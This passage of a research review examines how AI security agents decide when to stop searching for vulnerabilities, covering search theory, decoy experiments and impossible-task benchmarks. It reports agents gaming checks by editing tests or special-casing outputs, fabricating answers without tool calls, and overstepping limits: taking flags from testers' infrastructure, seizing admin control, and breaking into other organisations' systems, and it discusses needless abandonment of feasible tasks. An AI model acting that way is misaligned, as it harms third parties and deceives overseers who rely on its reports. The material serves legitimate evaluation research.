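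The usual existence guarantee, a promise of at least one weak host, also allows this inference. Suppose each of ten hosts has an independent 10% chance of being weak, and the designers discard any network with no weak host. In the networks they keep, each host starts with about a 15% chance, and if the first nine turn out not to be weak, the tenth must be. Once the agent finds a weak host, the guarantee has no further effect, and each unchecked host goes back to 10%.

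In real networks, unlike planted ones, clean checks often lower the chance that the remaining hosts are weak, because flaws tend to cluster. Suppose half of all networks are carelessly run, with 19% of hosts weak, and half are carefully run, with 1% weak. Any one host has a 10% chance of being weak. After nine clean checks, the network is probably a carefully run one, and the chance for the tenth host falls to 3.5%. An agent that has learned from puzzles to treat the last unchecked host as the likely answer would be wrong about most such networks.

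Elimination also depends on reliable checks. *An Introduction to Search Theory* (Braga, 1974), a guide for naval staff officers, gives an example in which the target has an 80% chance of being in one area and a 20% chance of being in another. If a perfect sensor finds nothing in the first area, the target must be in the second. But if the sensor detects a target only 60% of the time, there is still a 62% chance that the target is in the first area after a failed look, so the officer should search there again.

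Suppose exactly one of the ten hosts is weak and each check catches a weakness 80% of the time. If the agent checks nine hosts once each and finds nothing, the chance that the tenth is the weak one is only 36%. The agent more likely missed the weakness on one of the other nine. Even if each check caught 99% of weaknesses, the chance that the tenth host is the weak one would be only 92%.

### Choosing a host and knowing when to leave the network

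A guarantee that a network contains a weak host doesn't strengthen the case for continuing to search any particular host. If exactly one host in ten is weak and q = 0.2, five failed hours on one host reduce the chance that it is the weak one from 10% to 3.5%. The chance would fall by the same amount for a lone host with a 10% prior and no guarantee. With the guarantee, the lost probability moves to the other nine hosts.

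The agent should therefore switch. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a rule that David Blackwell and Black found independently. For each location, the searcher multiplies the current probability that the object is there by the chance that a look would find it, then divides by the time a look takes. The searcher goes wherever the result is highest. With ten identical hosts, the agent spends an hour on each and then starts again. According to a formula in the review, this search takes 45.5 hours on average, which costs $910 at $20 an hour and leaves an average profit of $90.

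In Blackwell's model, the searcher keeps looking until the object is found. Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, added a reward for finding the object and the option of stopping. He proved that when the reward is the same in every location, an optimal searcher either looks in the location that Blackwell's rule selects or stops.

Ross also found that an optimal searcher never needs to stop if the break-even beliefs of all the hosts add up to less than 1. A host's break-even belief is, as before, the cost of a look divided by the product of the detection chance and the reward. With a guarantee of exactly one weak host, the searcher's beliefs always add up to 1, so under this condition at least one host must be above its break-even point. In the example, each host's break-even belief is 0.1, so the condition holds for up to nine hosts. With ten, the total is exactly 1, and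 continuing is still at least as good as stopping.

This argument fails without a guarantee. Ross describes earlier work by Chew in which the object may not be in any of the boxes that the searcher can open. Ross treats this possibility as an extra box in which a search always misses the object. The existence guarantee rules out this extra box. Without it, as the searcher rules out the other boxes, the object becomes more likely to be in the extra one.

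A guarantee can also make it worth starting a search whose first checks lose money on average. Suppose exactly one of 80 hosts is weak, finding it earns $1,000, and each check costs $20 and is always accurate. The first check has a 1 in 80 chance of success, so its expected return is only $12.50. But each clean check raises the chance for the remaining hosts, and after 30 of them the next check has an expected return of $20. Finding the weak host takes 40.5 checks on average, which cost $810, so the search is profitable on average. If each host were instead weak independently with a chance of 1 in 80, clean checks would not raise the chance for the others, and no check would be worth $20.

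The one-step rule is therefore reliable for a single target but can stop too early when an agent searches several hosts under a guarantee. Looking two steps ahead can also fail. In one of Ross's two-box examples, a searcher who plans at most two looks should stop, but one who plans three should continue. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* (1973) adds a location that the searcher can't inspect and a penalty for giving up. If the penalty meets a certain condition, planning as many steps ahead as there are searchable locations is enough.

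### What goes wrong when the agent misjudges itself

All these calculations depend on q, the agent's own chance of success. With a 30% prior and the same costs as before, the best time to stop changes with q as follows.

| True chance of finding an existing flaw per hour | Hours before stopping | Belief that a flaw exists at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.08 |
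| 0.4 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.02 |

Very weak agents shouldn't start, and very strong ones can stop early because a few failures are convincing evidence that there is nothing to find. Agents in between should search longest. A short search could therefore reflect either great skill or very little, and the client who receives the null report may not know which. Halac, Kartik and Liu study a similar problem in *Contracts for Experimentation*, where a worker knows their own ability but the person paying them doesn't.

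An agent that overestimates q is too confident that a target is clean after a failed search. Suppose it believes q is 0.2 when it is really 0.05. It searches for seven hours when it shouldn't have started, and loses about $44 on average. If it finds nothing, it puts the chance of a flaw at 8%, but the correct figure is 23%. An agent that underestimates q makes the opposite mistakes. If it believes q is 0.05 when it is really 0.2, it doesn't search at all and misses an average gain of $115.

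When a target is guaranteed to contain a flaw, an agent that is certain its chance of finding it, q, is 0.2 won't learn from failure. It can't doubt that the flaw exists or that it is able to find it, so it keeps searching indefinitely, even if its real chance is close to zero. An agent that is unsure of q treats repeated failure as evidence that it isn't able to find the flaw.

Wrong beliefs about location also waste effort. Hong points out that a plan can be optimal under the searcher's beliefs and still do worse in reality than another plan. Suppose there are two areas, and one unit of effort in the area that contains the target has a 63% chance of finding it. Under the standard formula, a searcher who is 90% sure the target is in one area spends the first 2.2 units there, and all of that is wasted if the target is in the other. Hong proves that such a plan will still find the target if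 the search goes on long enough, but this holds only because the target is certain to be in one of the areas being searched.

Kishi and Tatsuno write that naval searchers learned to allow for errors in q during the 1968 search for the wreck of the submarine Scorpion. They propose testing the sensor during the search by scattering "dummies", false objects that give the same signals as the real one. If the searcher keeps finding dummies, the sensor is working, and failure to find the real object is strong evidence that it isn't there. That evidence is much weaker if the searcher finds no dummies either, because the sensor may be weak.

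Dummies help most when the searcher is very unsure of the sensor and needs a very high chance of finding the object if it exists. In one of Tatsuno and Kisi's examples, the object has a 50% chance of existing. To find it 99.9% of the time when it does exist, the search takes 13.3 units of time on average without dummies and 4.3 with them. With a target of 87%, the times are almost the same, 1.22 and 1.16. In the earlier paper, adding more dummies improved the results only slightly.

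An auditor could do something similar by adding a few known flaws to a copy of a real codebase. The agent's success at finding them would help estimate q, without guaranteeing that the code had any flaws of its own. Kishi and Tatsuno's dummies look exactly like the real object to the sensor, but the added flaws might be easier to find than real ones. In that case, the agent would overestimate q and trust its null reports too much.

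### Repeated attempts and hidden incentives

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful for a language model that keeps returning to the same idea. Many failed attempts are weak evidence unless the attempts differ. If seven hours of work only repeat the first hour's attempt, they provide one hour of evidence, and belief should fall from 30% to 25.5%, not to the 8% that the formula gives for seven independent hours. In Lin and colleagues' study, for example, the professionals would have learned little by trying the old Dell server again in another modern browser.

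The calculation also has to use the costs that influence the agent. A company may pay $20 an hour, but if the agent's training or instructions don't penalize time, any chance of success above zero is a reason to continue. Such an agent would use its whole budget on a target it considered almost certainly clean. A long search alone therefore can't show that an agent believes a flaw exists.

A penalty for giving up has a similar effect. Ross notes that penalising a searcher who stops empty-handed is equivalent to raising the reward for success by the same amount. In the example with a 30% prior, a $1,000 penalty for reporting no flaw lowers the break-even belief from 10% to 5% and lengthens the search from seven hours to ten. The penalty does not change the agent's beliefs after each failure. A test that gives no credit for a null report could therefore make an agent more persistent even if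 the agent doubted there was anything to find.

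## How agents spend effort when a target does not yield

As it works, an AI agent has to estimate how likely each suspicion is to be right, how long it will take to check, and when further searching is no longer worthwhile. After a failed attempt, it can form a new suspicion, keep checking an old one, repeat the same probe in case something went wrong, or move to another target. Several experiments recorded how agents divided their effort among these options, though nearly all the experiments used planted targets.

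### Forming and checking suspicions

The most detailed record is in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind BountyBench. The paper analyses 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities. When the model noticed something suspicious, such as a missing input check, it tried to find out whether an attacker could exploit it. It might trace data through the program, run the program, or write an input that should crash it.

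On average, the model formed 32 suspicions per run and started checking 24 of them. It abandoned 63% of these checks before reaching a conclusion, so it settled about nine of the 32. Checking took 73.8% of the running time and forming suspicions took 7.3%. A single check took about 11 times as long as forming a suspicion. The 73.8% is an upper bound because the researchers counted every ambiguous step as checking. They relied on Qwen3.8-Flash itself to label the steps.

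Abandoning a check can be sensible, because a suspicion that remains unresolved after an hour's work may be less promising than a new one. But an abandoned check leaves the question open. If an agent abandons checks during a run and finds nothing, it has ruled out much less than a user might assume from the running time, and the user should become only slightly more confident that the code is clean.

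### Code that only looks vulnerable

If an agent spends most of its time checking possible flaws, a defender can protect the real ones by giving it false ones to check. Zhang and colleagues built RedHerring, a system that adds decoys to a codebase and leaves its real flaws in place. Each decoy is code that resembles a real past vulnerability but that no input can trigger.

The dangerous-looking code sits behind a condition that resembles ordinary input processing. In one version, the program takes a number from the user, squares it and divides the result by a fixed number N. It runs this code only if the remainder is a particular value. The defender makes N by multiplying two secret primes and picks a remainder that no square can leave when divided by N.

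For example, the condition never holds when N = 77 and the remainder is 6. A number that leaves 6 when divided by 77 also leaves 6 when divided by 7, but squares divided by 7 leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can easily check this. The real N is 2,048 bits long, and the best known way to tell whether the condition can hold is to find N's two prime factors, which is far beyond the agent's budget.

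The main experiment used 70 versions of 33 open-source projects, all with known flaws. Five models searched each version with and without five decoys, for up to three hours. Every model found fewer real vulnerabilities with decoys present, with drops ranging from 38.7% for GLM-5.3 to 60.4% for Qwen3.8-Flash. The models used between 30.6% and 51.5% of their output tokens on decoys, and those that used a larger share also had larger drops.

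Each model searched each version only once per condition, so luck could explain some of the differences between models, but the loss appeared in all five. Claude and GPT models weren't included because they refused the task. The instructions told the agents to collect as many separate crashes as possible, and to stop only when the budget ran out or they believed no vulnerabilities were left, so the results are better evidence of how the agents divided their time than of how long they would have chosen to search.

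Extra code does little harm if it doesn't look dangerous. In a further test with Qwen3.8-Flash, Zhang and colleagues put harmless code behind a simple condition that was never true. The model spent more tokens on this code than on dangerous-looking code behind the same kind of condition, but lost fewer real finds. It could read the harmless code without finding anything suspicious to check. The dangerous-looking code was also less effective than a full decoy, because the model could rule it out by reading the condition.

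An agent cannot quickly rule out a full decoy. Its only evidence is failed attempts, which slowly lower its belief that the flaw is real. If it starts out 50% sure and expects each attempt to trigger a real flaw 20% of the time, it will still be about 25% sure after five failures.

In one run on libxml2, a library for reading XML files, Qwen3.8-Flash wrote that it suspected a red herring but kept returning to the same code. It submitted five inputs, none of which caused a crash. An agent can therefore persist without being convinced that a flaw exists, as long as it can't rule one out.

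### A warning about decoys

Zhang and colleagues next told Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys, and explained that a decoy looks vulnerable but can't be triggered. They included this notice in runs on both the code with decoys and the original code.

With the notice, the model spent about 30% of its tokens on decoys, down from about half, and the decoys cut its real finds by 37.2% instead of 60.4%. But the notice also made the model find fewer flaws in code that had no decoys. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model treating real leads with suspicion.

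The 37.2% figure compares warned runs only with other warned runs, so it leaves out this second loss, the flaws a model misses in the original code because it was warned. Suppose an unwarned model finds 100 flaws in the original code and about 40 once decoys are added. A warned model keeps about 63% of its finds when decoys are added, but it starts from fewer than 100. It therefore finds more flaws than the unwarned model in code with decoys only if the warning reduces its finds in the original code by fewer than about 37.

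The result shows that two short sentences about what a target may contain can change both where an agent spends its effort and how many real flaws it finds, though the evidence comes from one model, with one run per codebase in each condition. The notice tests the existence guarantee only indirectly, because it lowers the agent's confidence in each suspicion, whereas the guarantee concerns the target as a whole. Every codebase in the experiment had a known flaw, and nobody told the model that there might be nothing to find.

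### When the proof disappears

*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse of RedHerring by hiding the evidence of real flaws. The target was Juice Shop, a web shop built with many deliberate flaws. A relay between the shop and the agent could change any reply before the agent saw it. Each run with changed replies was matched with a run that had the same model, instructions and budget but unchanged replies. Five models produced 225 of these pairs, 75 for each of three flaws.

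One flaw was an SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the database executes it as a command. In the altered runs, every time the relay recognised an injection attempt, it made a successful login appear to fail or a search that had returned data appear empty. It hid evidence of the other two flaws only briefly.

| What the relay hid | For how long | Success in unaltered runs | Success in altered runs |
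|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of an SQL injection | Every recognised attempt | 44.0% | 0% |
| That a shopping basket belonged to another customer | First two attempts | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Password data inside a login token | First login | 84.0% | 58.7% |

Success here means that the agent obtained the evidence, reported the flaw and had a record of its work that supported the report.

Most agents became more active when the proof of the SQL injection failed to appear. After the first affected reply, an altered run had a median of 14 more actions and 9 more repetitions of earlier actions than its partner. The agents also switched more often between parts of the site and between types of injected text. The altered run had more actions in 64 of the 75 pairs.

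This extra activity did not recover the proof in any of the 75 altered runs. Chen and colleagues had left at least one way to get it, since the relay didn't recognise requests written in a less common form. But by their count, only 19 of the runs tried an alternative strategy for confirming the injection.

The runs were limited to 40 tool calls and 40 minutes, and the agents might have needed more time, so Chen and colleagues ran 18 more pairs with twice as long. Reports from 16 of the 18 unaltered runs established an SQL injection. Of the 18 reports from altered runs, 14 clearly did not and 4 were uncertain. They caution that allowing more tool calls might still make a difference.

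Repeating a failed attempt is sometimes worthwhile, though. In the basket test, the relay showed the true owner on the third attempt, so an agent that tried again could discover that the first two replies had been misleading. In the login test, logging in again was enough. Agents that obtained the password data nearly always used it, and 44 of those 45 runs ended in a supported report. After two failures, an agent can't tell whether another attempt would help. Real systems also sometimes fail for temporary reasons, so an agent that never repeated a probe would miss some flaws.

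### Why a hidden flaw differs from an absent one

The altered runs are the closest of these tests to a search for something that isn't there, but the flaw was still present and could leave other traces. Chen and colleagues changed only certain replies, so an agent might have seen real signs of an injection elsewhere on the site and been right to continue. A login page without the flaw would show no such signs, and an agent might abandon it sooner.

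The set-up also encouraged the agents to expect a flaw. Their instructions named the area to test but not the vulnerable page. Juice Shop is a well-known training target, so a model may have learned about its flaws before the test. Chen and colleagues didn't measure what the agents believed, so the extra actions may not reflect a firm belief that the flaw existed.

The comparison also can't show whether 14 extra actions were too many. An agent in an unaltered run could get its proof and start on the report while the agent in the paired altered run still had a reason to search, so even an ideal searcher would usually work longer in the altered run. A fairer test of an absent flaw would compare the altered runs with runs on a copy of the shop that differs only in having the flaw repaired. If agents gave up sooner on the repaired copy, traces of the hidden flaw would explain part of their persistence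 in the altered runs.

### Searching one target or many

A stuck agent can also switch targets, which is often the right choice when several look equally promising. But it has to notice when one starts to deserve more attention than the others.

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, describes agents that did worse when they had to choose where to look. Wiz, a cloud security company, worked with Irregular to build ten websites with flaws modelled on real ones. Three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each solved the same nine challenges when the testers gave them a specific site. The testers then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find flaws anywhere on it. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

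With this broader scope, the agents jumped between subdomains, tested for superficial problems and rarely followed a promising lead in depth. A human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared. ARTEMIS showed a similar weakness on the university network, where it reported minor faults on a host and missed the serious one.

Both versions of the test had the existence guarantee and a flag to confirm success, so the higher cost came from having to choose where to look. The cost would probably be higher still in a real domain, where many sites would have no flaw the agent could find and there would be no flags. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that agents kept working because of the flags when they might otherwise have stopped after partial progress.

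Agents given a specific site sometimes searched too narrowly. One challenge had a folder that anyone on the internet could open. A human tester would normally find it early by trying a long list of common folder names, but the agents wrote their own lists. When a list lacked the right name, they moved on to more sophisticated attacks and never found the folder. They also failed the tenth challenge in every run, because they kept attacking the target directly when the information they needed was on a different public website.

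### A real guarantee applied to the wrong place

A real investigation by Wiz produced a more extreme example. Wiz's monitoring software had detected suspicious activity on a customer's server, and the company wanted to know how the intruder had got in. An investigator gave an agent three directories from an initial scan. The agent treated the task as a search for a sophisticated flaw in those directories, and made about 500 tool calls in an hour without exploiting anything.

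The investigator then ran a broader scan and found an administration page that accepted a default password, which took about five minutes. This time isn't directly comparable to the agent's, because the investigator had already watched the agent fail and knew a different approach was needed.

Unusually for a real system, the server in this case came with something close to an existence guarantee. Somebody appeared to have broken in, so there was probably a way in. This evidence applied to the server as a whole, but the agent searched as if it applied to the three directories. The investigator concluded from the same evidence that something else must be there. A guarantee can therefore help a searcher leave a dead end, but only if the searcher knows what the guarantee covers.

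Agents can also widen a search further than their testers intended. In one of the Wiz and Irregular challenges, an agent that had run out of ways to attack the website took the flag from the testers' infrastructure. In 2026, agents under test broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) link these break-ins partly to agents making no progress on their assigned targets.

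### How people respond to decoys

The best comparison with human attackers is an experiment that varied both whether a network had decoys and whether participants were told about them. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes its design. The participants were professional red-teamers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to test their defences. Each worked alone for a day on a copy of the same network of 50 real machines. In half of the conditions, the network also had 50 decoys, which responded to scans much like real machines but could never be exploited.

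The researchers left out flags because they would have changed the participants' motivation and behaviour. Participants decided for themselves what was worth reporting. Some of the real machines had a planted weakness, a well-known Windows flaw called EternalBlue, so there was always something to find.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed results for 123 participants. Those told about deception received one extra sentence: "There may be deception on the network."

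| Condition | Participants | Successful exploits reported per person | EternalBlue success messages | EternalBlue failure messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 235 | 1,121 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 95 | 1,092 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 93 | 3,015 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 107 | 1,098 |

The paper has two inconsistencies that affect this table. One passage says that the groups with decoys received the extra sentence, but the list of conditions and the rest of the analysis assign it to the groups that were told. The paper also gives a combined average of 1.4 successful exploits for the two groups with decoys, which is impossible if their separate averages are 2.3 and 1.9. The difference between the groups with and without decoys was statistically significant, but the exact averages are less certain.

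People who faced decoys without knowing it received nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think this was because these participants kept retrying attacks that couldn't work, often blaming themselves or their tools. In search theory terms, they attributed failure to a low chance of finding the flaw and kept believing it was there. Participants who knew about possible deception had another explanation for failure, and they received about as many failure messages as the groups without decoys. However, the difference in messages wasn't statistically significant, and the 3,015 failures came from only 16 people.

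People who were warned set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't. They also chose more decoys as targets in their main attack tool, an average of 3.4 compared with 1.7. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that participants went looking for the deception, and one participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

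Other measures gave the opposite result. According to a thesis by Ferguson-Walter quoted in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025), people who weren't warned set off significantly more decoy alarms for scans, probes and other contact. Perhaps the warned group sought out decoys early and deliberately, while the unwarned group kept running into them. The warning may also have affected people emotionally. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that participants who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration.

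Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that decoys combined with a warning had the greatest overall effect on attackers. A later analysis of the network traffic, *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, supports the view that decoys are more effective when attackers know about them, and suggests the effect lasts. These results seem to conflict with the RedHerring result, in which a warning made decoys less effective.

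Much of the conflict comes from which groups are compared. People who had both decoys and a warning reported 77% fewer successful exploits than people who had neither, and people who had only decoys reported 73% fewer. RedHerring compares warned agents with other warned agents. When the human averages are compared the same way, decoys reduced successes by 73% among people who weren't warned and by 60% among people who were. On this measure, the warning also weakened the decoys' effect on people, though by less than it did for Qwen3.8-Flash.

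On the network without decoys, people who were warned about possible deception reported 43% fewer successful exploits than people who weren't. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues don't report a significant difference between these two groups, so this could be chance. But if the effect is real, experienced professionals missed real weaknesses, as the model did, because they suspected decoys that weren't there.

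## How agents end a search: giving up, declaring completion or running out of budget

The agents and professionals in these experiments all stopped searching eventually. How a search ends affects what its user can conclude from it.

| Ending | What happens | If the target has a flaw | If the target seemed clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven find | The agent exploits a flaw and provides evidence | Correct | Shows that the target wasn't clean |
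| Unsupported claim | The agent reports a flaw without good evidence | Sometimes correct | Wrong |
| Null report | The agent reports no exploitable flaw and describes what it checked | Misses the flaw | Correct |
| Early sign-off | The agent declares itself finished with much of the target unchecked | Often misses the flaw | Correct, but poorly supported |
| Budget limit | The scaffold stops the agent while it is still working | Unresolved | Unresolved |

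Giving up and declaring completion can look alike from outside. Codex signalled that it was finished after less than 20 minutes on the university network, but the short run alone doesn't show whether it had run out of ideas or thought it had done enough. In search theory, an agent that finds most flaws quickly should also stop early. A run that reaches the budget limit reveals even less about the agent's judgement, because the scaffold ended it. The agent may have been close to finding a flaw, or it may have been willing to search a clean target indefinitely.

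### Why planted tests can't identify a correct null report

If every target in a test has a flaw, every report of no flaw is a miss. An agent that finds nothing gets the same score whether it searched carefully for hours or gave up after a minute, and the test doesn't measure what it would have done on a clean target.

Suppose two agents each prove a flaw in 60 of 100 flawed targets and write null reports on the other 40. On 100 clean targets, the first agent writes 95 null reports, while the second writes 40 and makes false claims about the rest. Both agents would score 60% on a test with only the flawed targets. Across all 200 targets, however, 40 of the first agent's 135 null reports (30%) concern flawed targets, compared with 40 of the second agent's 80 (50%). Half of all the targets are flawed, so a null report from the first agent is evidence that a target is clean, but one from the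 second is no evidence either way.

Such a test also does not penalize wrong guesses. A stuck agent that submits a doubtful claim scores zero at worst, the same as if it had reported finding nothing.

### Tasks with a missing tool

Impossible tasks test more directly whether an agent knows when to stop. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 such tasks from four existing benchmarks in which agents call software tools, for example to make a payment. They ran three models on the original tasks, noted which tools appeared in every successful run, and removed those tools. Two people checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. In about half of the others, a remaining tool could replace the missing one.

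The instructions told each agent to assess whether it could complete the task before starting, and to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing. The nine models still continued on between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the impossible tasks. Depending on the model, these runs used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which an agent had continued and produced an answer. In 91 of them, the agent had written the answer without calling any of the required tools, perhaps because it had memorised the answer from a public dataset. An agent that did the equivalent in a security audit would be making an unsupported claim.

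Splitting the work between two models reduced this error sharply. A planner first lists the capabilities that the task requires, and an executor then calls the tools. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% as a planner with GPT-OSS-120B as the executor. But Cheng and colleagues ran these pairs only on impossible tasks. A planner that refused everything would score perfectly on these, so the result doesn't show how many feasible tasks the pairs would have refused. The single-agent results don't show how often agents refused feasible tasks either, because the success rate on the original tasks doesn't separate needless refusals from failed attempts.

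Longer reasoning reduced wrong continuation by 14.6 percentage points in two mid-sized Qwen models but slightly increased it in the largest, which tended to suggest workarounds when it should have stopped. Larger models didn't always do better, since the largest Llama 3.1 model continued more often than a smaller one.

An agent can recognise a missing tool much more easily than the absence of a vulnerability, because it can compare the request with its list of tools before doing any work. An agent auditing code has no comparable list that would show there is nothing to find.

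### Recognising a problem and continuing anyway

An agent can notice that a task is impossible and still not stop. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind ATOBench) measured noticing and stopping separately. The study altered command-line tasks and simulated customer-service tasks so that GPT-5.5 couldn't properly complete them. Some lacked something essential, such as a task that required recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. Others had contradictory requirements. The rest were traps, in which the problem appeared only after the agent had started work. The study also included the original tasks, to see whether the agent gave up when it shouldn't.

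To succeed on an altered task, the agent had to identify the problem, avoid inventing a result, and formally abandon the task for the right reason. GPT-5.5 identified the problem in 54 of 64 altered command-line tasks but met all three requirements in only 26.

Traps were the hardest cases, and they most resemble a vulnerability search, where the only evidence that there is nothing to find comes from the search itself. On 11 customer-service traps not used to tune the scaffold, the agent never correctly abandoned the task, before or after tuning.

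This tuning was an automated search for better prompts and control flow, without retraining the model. When the search rewarded only correct abandonment, success on the altered command-line tasks rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. A separate search that also rewarded solving the original tasks raised correct abandonment from 53.1% to 76.6% and the share of original tasks solved from 55.8% to 72.1%. All three gains were measured on the tasks used for tuning, so they may overstate how well the scaffolds would do on other tasks.

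Chen and colleagues tested the customer-service scaffolds on 32 new altered tasks and their 32 original versions.

| Scaffold | Altered tasks correctly abandoned | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Tuned for abandonment only | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Tuned for both | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

Tuning the scaffold for abandonment alone brought no benefit on the new tasks, and the agent solved ten fewer of the original ones. It never formally gave up on any of these original tasks, so formal abandonment did not cause the loss. Needless giving up did occur among 45 original command-line tasks, at an average rate of 4.4% with the scaffold tuned for abandonment only and 0.7% with the one tuned for both.

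Asking the agent once to reconsider also helped on customer-service tasks. With the scaffold tuned for both goals, the agent corrected 58% of its wrong judgements about whether a task was feasible and reversed only 2.5% of its correct ones. On the command-line tasks, which Chen and colleagues scored differently, the same request turned no failures into successes.

A scaffold can also abandon a task for the agent. In one variant, 53 of the 64 altered command-line tasks ended with a valid notice of abandonment, but the scaffold wrote all 53. A tester who counted only the notices would have wrongly attributed those decisions to the model.

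### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Agents that can't succeed honestly sometimes cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the automatic tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might call for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires that function to reject 7. Any program that passes must violate the specification, so every pass counts as cheating.

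In one version, Zhong and colleagues changed one expected result in each task. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks when they came from real software projects, but on 2.9% of simpler ones. Some models edited the tests after being told not to. Others added a special case to the program that returned the wrong answer only for the tested input.

Giving models an explicit way to exit a task greatly reduced cheating in some of them. Zhong and colleagues told the models to request human intervention if they found an error in the task, and submitting this request ended the run immediately. On software tasks whose tests contradicted each other, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. By contrast, allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33%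 to 38%.

These rates are approximate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 software tasks in one version and 66 of 348 in the other because their changed test files were broken in unintended ways.

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran Anthropic's 5.5 models on the simpler tasks and found that Sonnet cheated on 21.7%, Opus on 2.8% and Haiku on 1.7%. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks of the same kind. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and reported the contradiction in 238 of them, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. Different tasks and instructions may explain why Sonnet cheated in one experiment but not the other. On ordinary coding benchmarks, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly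 Capable Agents* (2026) reports that cheating generally increased from one model release to the next, until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend.

Two AI judges read the reasoning from all 467 cheating runs in Ozer and Nti's experiment and agreed that in 97% of them the agent had recognised the contradiction between the specification and a test. Ozer and Nti then added an instruction to follow the specification, leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, which they described as an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs with this instruction.

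A security agent that can't find a flaw faces a similar choice between reporting failure and getting the flag by some other route. Permission to report a problem might help it less than it helps a coding agent, which can point to the test that contradicts the specification. An agent searching a clean program has only its failed attempts to report.

### How training could discourage giving up

Suppose an agent earns one point in training for each task it solves and nothing otherwise. If every task has a solution, giving up earns nothing and continuing might earn the point, so the agent has no reason to stop unless it is penalized for using time or tokens. Adding impossible tasks doesn't change this if giving up still earns nothing, so the agent also needs credit for stopping correctly.

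Impossible tasks can even make the problem worse if training rewards workarounds. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrative control of the machine, used this to change the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

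The agents in the tests that led to the break-in rarely gave up. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models before the incident, though this doesn't prove that they were impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had created. OpenAI's account is consistent with the idea that training encouraged this persistence, but it includes no comparison with a similar model that earned credit for stopping.

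Research on question answering offers more controlled evidence. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard training that rewards correct answers could reduce models' refusals to answer unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, the models regained much of their ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement carried over to factual questions. But a model can recognise an unanswerable maths problem by reading it, whereas a search agent has to decide when enough attempts have failed. The results therefore suggest a possible cause of excessive persistence in search agents but don't show how large its effect is.

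People also give up sooner when they rarely find anything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, largely because they stopped looking too soon. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search*, found that when 98% of the images contained a target, people took longer to decide that nothing was there and made more false reports. An existence guarantee raises the share to 100%. A language model may not respond to frequency as people do, but these results suggest that a searcher used to planted targets could be slow to give up and prone to false reports.

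### Exits that agents rarely use

Some security scaffolds let an agent give up. The scaffold released with *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao and colleagues, 2024), a set of capture-the-flag challenges, has a command for this. Every challenge in the benchmark has a solution, so an agent that uses the command always fails the challenge.

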